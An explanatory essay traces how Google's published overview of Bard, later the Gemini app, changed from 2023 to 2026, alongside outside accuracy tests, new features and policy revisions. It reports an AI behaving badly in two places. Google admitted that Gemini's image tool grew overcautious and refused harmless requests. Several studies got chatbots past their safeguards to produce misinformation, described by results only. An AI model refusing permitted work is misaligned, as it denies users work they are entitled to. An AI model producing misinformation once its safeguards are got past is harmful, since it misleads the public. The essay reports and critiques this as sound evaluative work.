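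Other tests had mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried 100 prompts on Bard and got misinformation from 76 of them, according to Prakash. The Center for Countering Digital Hate noted that ChatGPT-4 had advanced all 100 false narratives in a NewsGuard test, so Bard may have been somewhat better than its main rival. Democracy Reporting International's *ChatGPT vs. Bard*, a smaller test, got around Bard's safeguards only once and found ChatGPT easier to manipulate.

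Differences in persistence and choice of topics could explain much of this spread. Democracy Reporting International found that both chatbots were less likely to produce false information on topics that fact-checkers had covered for years, such as vaccines. Vaccines were also among Bard's best themes in the larger test, although it still failed half the time on that theme.

Google did not dispute the 78 failures in the response that Prakash published. It said Bard's guardrails followed its AI Principles, but acknowledged that such an early product could give "inaccurate or inappropriate" results. A spokesperson cited policies that forbid using Bard to spread hatred or misinform, and the company added that users' experiments would help it improve the chatbot. The policies make users partly responsible, but they are unlikely to deter someone who sets out to spread false stories.

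### How people used the document

Critics in 2023 mostly targeted the chatbot rather than Manyika's overview of it. To show what Google had promised about safety, the Center for Countering Digital Hate quoted the AI Principles and listed the launch-day blog post as a source. It did not list the overview, in which Google openly admitted the weakness the center was testing.

Lozić and Štular cited Google's overview, together with two sources on LaMDA, at the end of a paragraph on what Bard was. They gave figures for LaMDA, including its size of up to 137 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They also inferred that Bard consulted an external search system because LaMDA could. The overview did not establish that, and MIT Technology Review had reported the opposite when Bard launched. By the time they tested Bard in August 2023, it no longer ran on LaMDA.

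*Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a study of how well chatbots understand language, likewise listed Bard at 137 billion parameters, the size of the full LaMDA model, although Google had launched Bard with a smaller version. The mistake is understandable, since a methods section normally states a model's size and Google had published a figure for LaMDA but none for Bard.

Researchers also had no good substitute for the missing details of Bard's training data. *Large language models and bariatric surgery patient education*, which compared the readability of chatbots' advice on weight-loss surgery, acknowledged that the specific sources used to train Bard and ChatGPT were "not entirely known". Omiye and colleagues could count the answers that repeated a debunked claim about race, but without knowing how Google and its competitors had trained the models, they could not tell why a chatbot got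 one question right and the next one wrong.

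## The October 2023 revision and the Gemini app overview that followed

On October 19, 2023, Google issued a revised overview, with Hsiao's name beside Manyika's. The company now called it a "living document", which implied that it would keep the text up to date as Bard changed. PaLM 2 had replaced LaMDA in May, so Google changed the reference to LaMDA to "one of our most capable large language models". That phrase could stay accurate after a change of model, but readers could no longer tell which model the overview described. In December Google began moving Bard to Gemini Pro, according to its *Release Notes*, a running list of changes to the chatbot.

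The revision also seems to have dropped a remark that factual errors, though unwelcome where accuracy matters, can help with creative work. Perhaps someone at Google thought the remark sounded complacent, but it reappeared in 2024.

### What Google changed in Bard that September

A month before the revision, Google rebuilt the "Google it" button. At launch, the button only suggested searches, and users had to compare the results with Bard's answer themselves. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) described a new version. When a user clicked the button, Bard looked for web pages that supported or contradicted each statement in its answer and highlighted the statements it could evaluate.

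Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* gives an example. Bard had written a history of the band Radiohead, and the check turned many of its sentences green, with links to supporting web pages. One sentence turned brown, the colour for a likely mistake. It credited the band with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards, but Radiohead had never won a Brit.

A green highlight was weaker evidence than it looked, because it meant only that Search had found a page that seemed to support the sentence. Google warned that Search found these pages separately, so they didn't show where Bard had got its information. One page that seemed to support the ZZ plant's wrong Latin name might have been Google's own launch post, which printed the mistake above the correction. Platformer pointed out that users still had to open the links to check that Bard had interpreted them correctly.

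Krawczyk, the product director who had demonstrated the original button, told Platformer that Bard didn't run the check on every answer because people often asked for poems or emails, which rarely need fact-checking. This is reasonable, but keeping the check optional left the old weakness in place, since people have little reason to press a button when an answer already looks right. Krawczyk also suggested that Google might have made "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake", though Bard did so only when asked and relied on Search for the evidence.

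On the same day, Google introduced extensions, which let Bard fetch information from other Google services. Google turned on Maps, YouTube, Flights and Hotels by default, but users had to enable Gmail, Docs and Drive. Bard could now read a user's Gmail with permission, six months after it had generated a false answer listing Gmail as a source of its training data. Pinsky promised that human reviewers would not see this material and that Google would not use it for advertising or to train the model.

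The first results were poor. When Platformer's reviewer asked Bard for the oldest email from a friend, it returned one from 2021, though the two had corresponded for twenty years. When asked which messages needed a prompt reply, it chose spam about printer ink. The double-check button didn't help with answers like these. Bard did better at planning a trip to Japan, with flights and hotels on which Google could earn a commission.

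Google also let website owners stop it from using their pages to improve Bard and Vertex AI, its service for developers. Romain (2023), in *An update on web publisher controls*, announced the instruction for opting out, Google-Extended, which a site can add to its robots.txt file, where sites tell visiting programs what they may collect. Google's ordinary programs still visit the site, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI*, and the instruction only limits what the company does with the pages.

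This opt-out was much more definite than Manyika's promise to work with publishers. But it came late, because Bard had been public for six months and an opt-out can't remove a page from a model that has already learned from it. It also didn't cover the AI-written answers that Google was then testing in Search. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that publishers should manage those with the controls for Search. Those controls can also remove a page from ordinary search results, so a site that uses them could lose the readers it gets from Google.

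### The new name and the pause on images of people

On February 8, 2024, Google renamed Bard to Gemini, after its new family of models. A week earlier it had added an image generation tool, and within three weeks it had to stop the tool from making pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) admitted that some pictures were inaccurate or even offensive, and gave two causes.

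Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce one ethnic group. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests because it wrongly classified them as sensitive.

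The refusals were what Manyika had called false positives a year earlier. The inaccurate pictures fit less easily into his list, because Google's correction for a known bias caused the error. Raghavan would not promise that there would be no more embarrassing results, and advised people to rely on Google Search for current events and contested subjects.

### What changed between the launch text and July 2024

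The next known version of the overview is dated July 25, 2024. Manyika and Hsiao, in *An overview of the Gemini app*, kept the plan of the launch text and some of its examples, including the peanut butter sandwich and the book that doesn't exist. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Launch text, spring 2023 | Gemini app overview, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | Five | Six, with "multiple perspectives" now separate from bias |
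| Faults learned from training text | "Stereotypes" | "Overgeneralizations" |
| Protection against bad answers | "Technical guardrails" | "Policy guidelines" |
| What the red team looks for | Errors, unfairness and potential harm | Departures from the guidelines and from Google's stated approach to Gemini |
| Mathematical word problems | A warning that the model predicts answers and does not calculate them | No mention |
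| Length of conversations | A section on the limited number of turns | No mention |
| Outside sources | "Grounded in Google's understanding of quality information" | Retrieval from Google Search, extensions and uploaded files |
| Marking AI-made content | No mention | SynthID watermarks |

Manyika and Hsiao did not mention the pause or give reasons for their changes. The trouble over images may have influenced some of them, especially the new section on perspectives, but the timing alone can't establish a connection.

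The change from guardrails to guidelines is a change from a mechanism that blocks answers to a standard for deciding which answers to block. Gemini still filtered and ranked its drafts as Bard had, but it now checked them against guidelines that Google had published. Nobody outside the company could read the safety parameters mentioned in the launch text, but a user who thought Gemini had wrongly refused a prompt could at least look up the rule.

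A published list also gives a red team something definite to test against, but testers may pay less attention to faults nobody listed, like the bad advice on landing a plane if no guideline had covered it. Manyika and Hsiao wrote that the testing also served accuracy, objectivity and nuance, so testers may have looked for more than violations of the guidelines.

"Overgeneralizations" is a milder and vaguer word than "stereotypes". It also covers errors that aren't about people, such as a chatbot's assumption that all plants need daily watering. The surrounding passage still openly lists gender, religious and ethnic bias among the faults Google had seen.

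In the section on perspectives, Manyika and Hsiao added a test that the launch text lacked: Gemini should offer several views when the answer can't be verified from primary or authoritative sources, unless the user has asked for a particular point of view. Among the 2023 failures, the test works for the claim of genocide in the Donbas, which authoritative sources can address. It helps less with the question of whether slavery was beneficial, because no document can verify a moral judgement. Read literally, the test would have Gemini list pros and cons again.

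Google's aim for persona also changed slightly. It had been fine-tuning Bard towards "objective, neutral responses", but for Gemini it aimed for "objective responses". Google may have dropped "neutral" because it had noticed that neutral answers can be bad, or it may just have been shortening the text.

On adversarial prompting, Manyika and Hsiao now admitted that some users' prompts had drawn answers that were nonsensical or contrary to Google's approach. In their short summary of this limitation, they referred to "nonsensical prompts or questions rarely asked in the real world". That understates the problem, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate had asked Bard for propaganda on subjects such as vaccines and the climate, which is not an unusual thing for people to want.

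### How Gemini looks things up

The word "grounded" had been ambiguous at launch. Manyika and Hsiao kept it and changed "quality information" to "authoritative information", but this time they also explained that Gemini uses outside sources. In this technique, called retrieval augmentation, Gemini turns the user's prompt into a search query and uses the results to write its answer.

Each of those steps can fail. Suppose a user asks how often to water a ZZ plant in winter. Gemini might search for the wrong plant, or find the right page and take its advice for summer as advice for winter. It might also understand the page perfectly and then attach the wrong link to the answer. If each step went right 95 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, all three would go right in about 86 percent of answers ($0.95^3 \approx 0.857$). That would leave roughly one answer in seven with a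 fault, even when Search had worked as it should. (The 95 percent is invented, as Google published no such figure.)

Manyika and Hsiao described these sources of error and added that people should not judge the tools behind Gemini by its answers. This is fair to Search, since Search doesn't control how Gemini uses its results. It is also convenient for Google, which earns much of its money from Search.

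Publishers who had opted out through Google-Extended gained some protection, because Gemini would not use their pages for grounding either. Google told a UK parliamentary committee that its grounding service for developers follows the same rule and that such pages can stay in Google Search.

The training section was much more detailed than before. Google filtered its data for quality and removed material likely to lead to answers that break its policies. It also searched the data for questions from the tests it would later use to evaluate the model and removed them, for much the same reason that Plevris and colleagues had given Bard original problems. Google chose the mixture of data by first testing different mixtures on smaller models.

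For the later stages, experts wrote example answers or reviewed answers that another model had written. Google then used RLHF, as it had for Bard. Manyika and Hsiao stated that the goal was "the most widely preferred responses", which are not necessarily the most accurate.

SynthID addresses the separate problem of identifying AI-generated content. For images, it changes the pixels in a way that people can't see but software can detect. For text, it slightly shifts the choice among likely next words, which leaves a statistical pattern across a long enough passage. Neither watermark shows whether the content is accurate, so a paragraph with the false claim that Radiohead won nine Brit Awards could still carry one.

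### A living document that stopped changing

In August 2026 the web version of Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* was still dated July 25, 2024, and promised periodic updates. It described Gems, customised versions of the chatbot, as "coming soon", although Google had let users share their Gems since September 2025. It named Hsiao as the head of the app more than a year after Woodward took over.

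The date doesn't reliably identify the wording either. The PDF and web page of the overview are both dated July 2024, but only the PDF has a sentence presenting the double-check feature as Google's response to invented information. Quotations from this overview therefore need to specify which copy they use.

Some of what Google left out in 2024 was already out of date, including the warning about word problems. Google's *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*, from June 2023, compared an LLM to a person who must blurt out the first answer that comes to mind and can't stop to do the arithmetic. To fix this, Google had Bard recognise prompts that call for calculation and run code in the background. The code does the arithmetic reliably, though the model can still set up the problem wrongly. Plevris and colleagues had tested Bard just before this change.

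Manyika's warning about word problems would now mislead readers, because later models went far beyond arithmetic. In July 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced that an advanced version of Gemini in its Deep Think mode had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The organisers set new problems every year, so the model could not have copied published solutions. Bard had failed most of the much easier original problems it faced in 2023. In December 2025 Google offered a version of Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan and said that it explores several hypotheses at once.

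The warning about accuracy has held up much better. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. According to the EBU's press release (2025), one in five had a major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information.

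Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers. Most of these issues involved sourcing, so the figure is not a rate of false answers. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants. An assistant might, for example, attribute a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. This is a serious fault in an app that offers links as the way to check its answers, because a user who trusts the named source may not look any further.

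The assistants as a group showed signs of improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compared the EBU study with one the BBC had published in February 2025, and reported that the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 percent. The 37 percent figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the EBU study, since the share for the whole study was 45 percent. Google released Gemini 3 a month after the EBU study came out, and newer models may cite sources better.

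The EBU was still relying on these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news. In August Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. In some cases they did so even after Full Fact had published a correction, so being able to search the web evidently doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find the right page or rely on it.

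Google had also begun to give Gemini the ability to carry out tasks. In November 2025 it introduced Gemini Agent, which can work through a task in several steps and use a web browser, and in May 2026 it announced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs continuously. All six limitations in the 2024 overview concern bad answers, but an agent can also take a bad action, such as sending an email by mistake, which the double-check button can't undo. Google designed Gemini Agent to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or buys something, which helps if the user reads the request carefully.

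In February 2025, Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also announced a new version of Google's AI Principles. It dropped the list of four kinds of application that the company had promised not to pursue, including its promises on weapons and surveillance. Google kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and it still requires that likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. The change probably makes little difference for a chatbot, because the weighing of benefits and risks was always the part that mattered for Bard. But Manyika and Hsiao wrote that Google had launched Bard "in accordance with our AI Principles", and readers who look up the principles today will find a different version from the one in force in 2023.

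Google now keeps most current information elsewhere. Its policy guidelines cover what Gemini should avoid producing, and its release notes record new features. In 2023 those notes often included a warning. When Google announced that Bard could run code, for example, it added that "Bard won't always get it right". When it introduced three new models in 2026, Google instead told users that they could tackle their tasks or projects "with greater confidence".

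Google publishes test results in model cards, which are technical summaries of individual models. These include the kind of figures that Manyika left out in 2023, but they describe only the model, and the Gemini app adds retrieval, a safety check and a ranking step. A model could score very well on the tests in its card and still attach the wrong source to a news story in the app.
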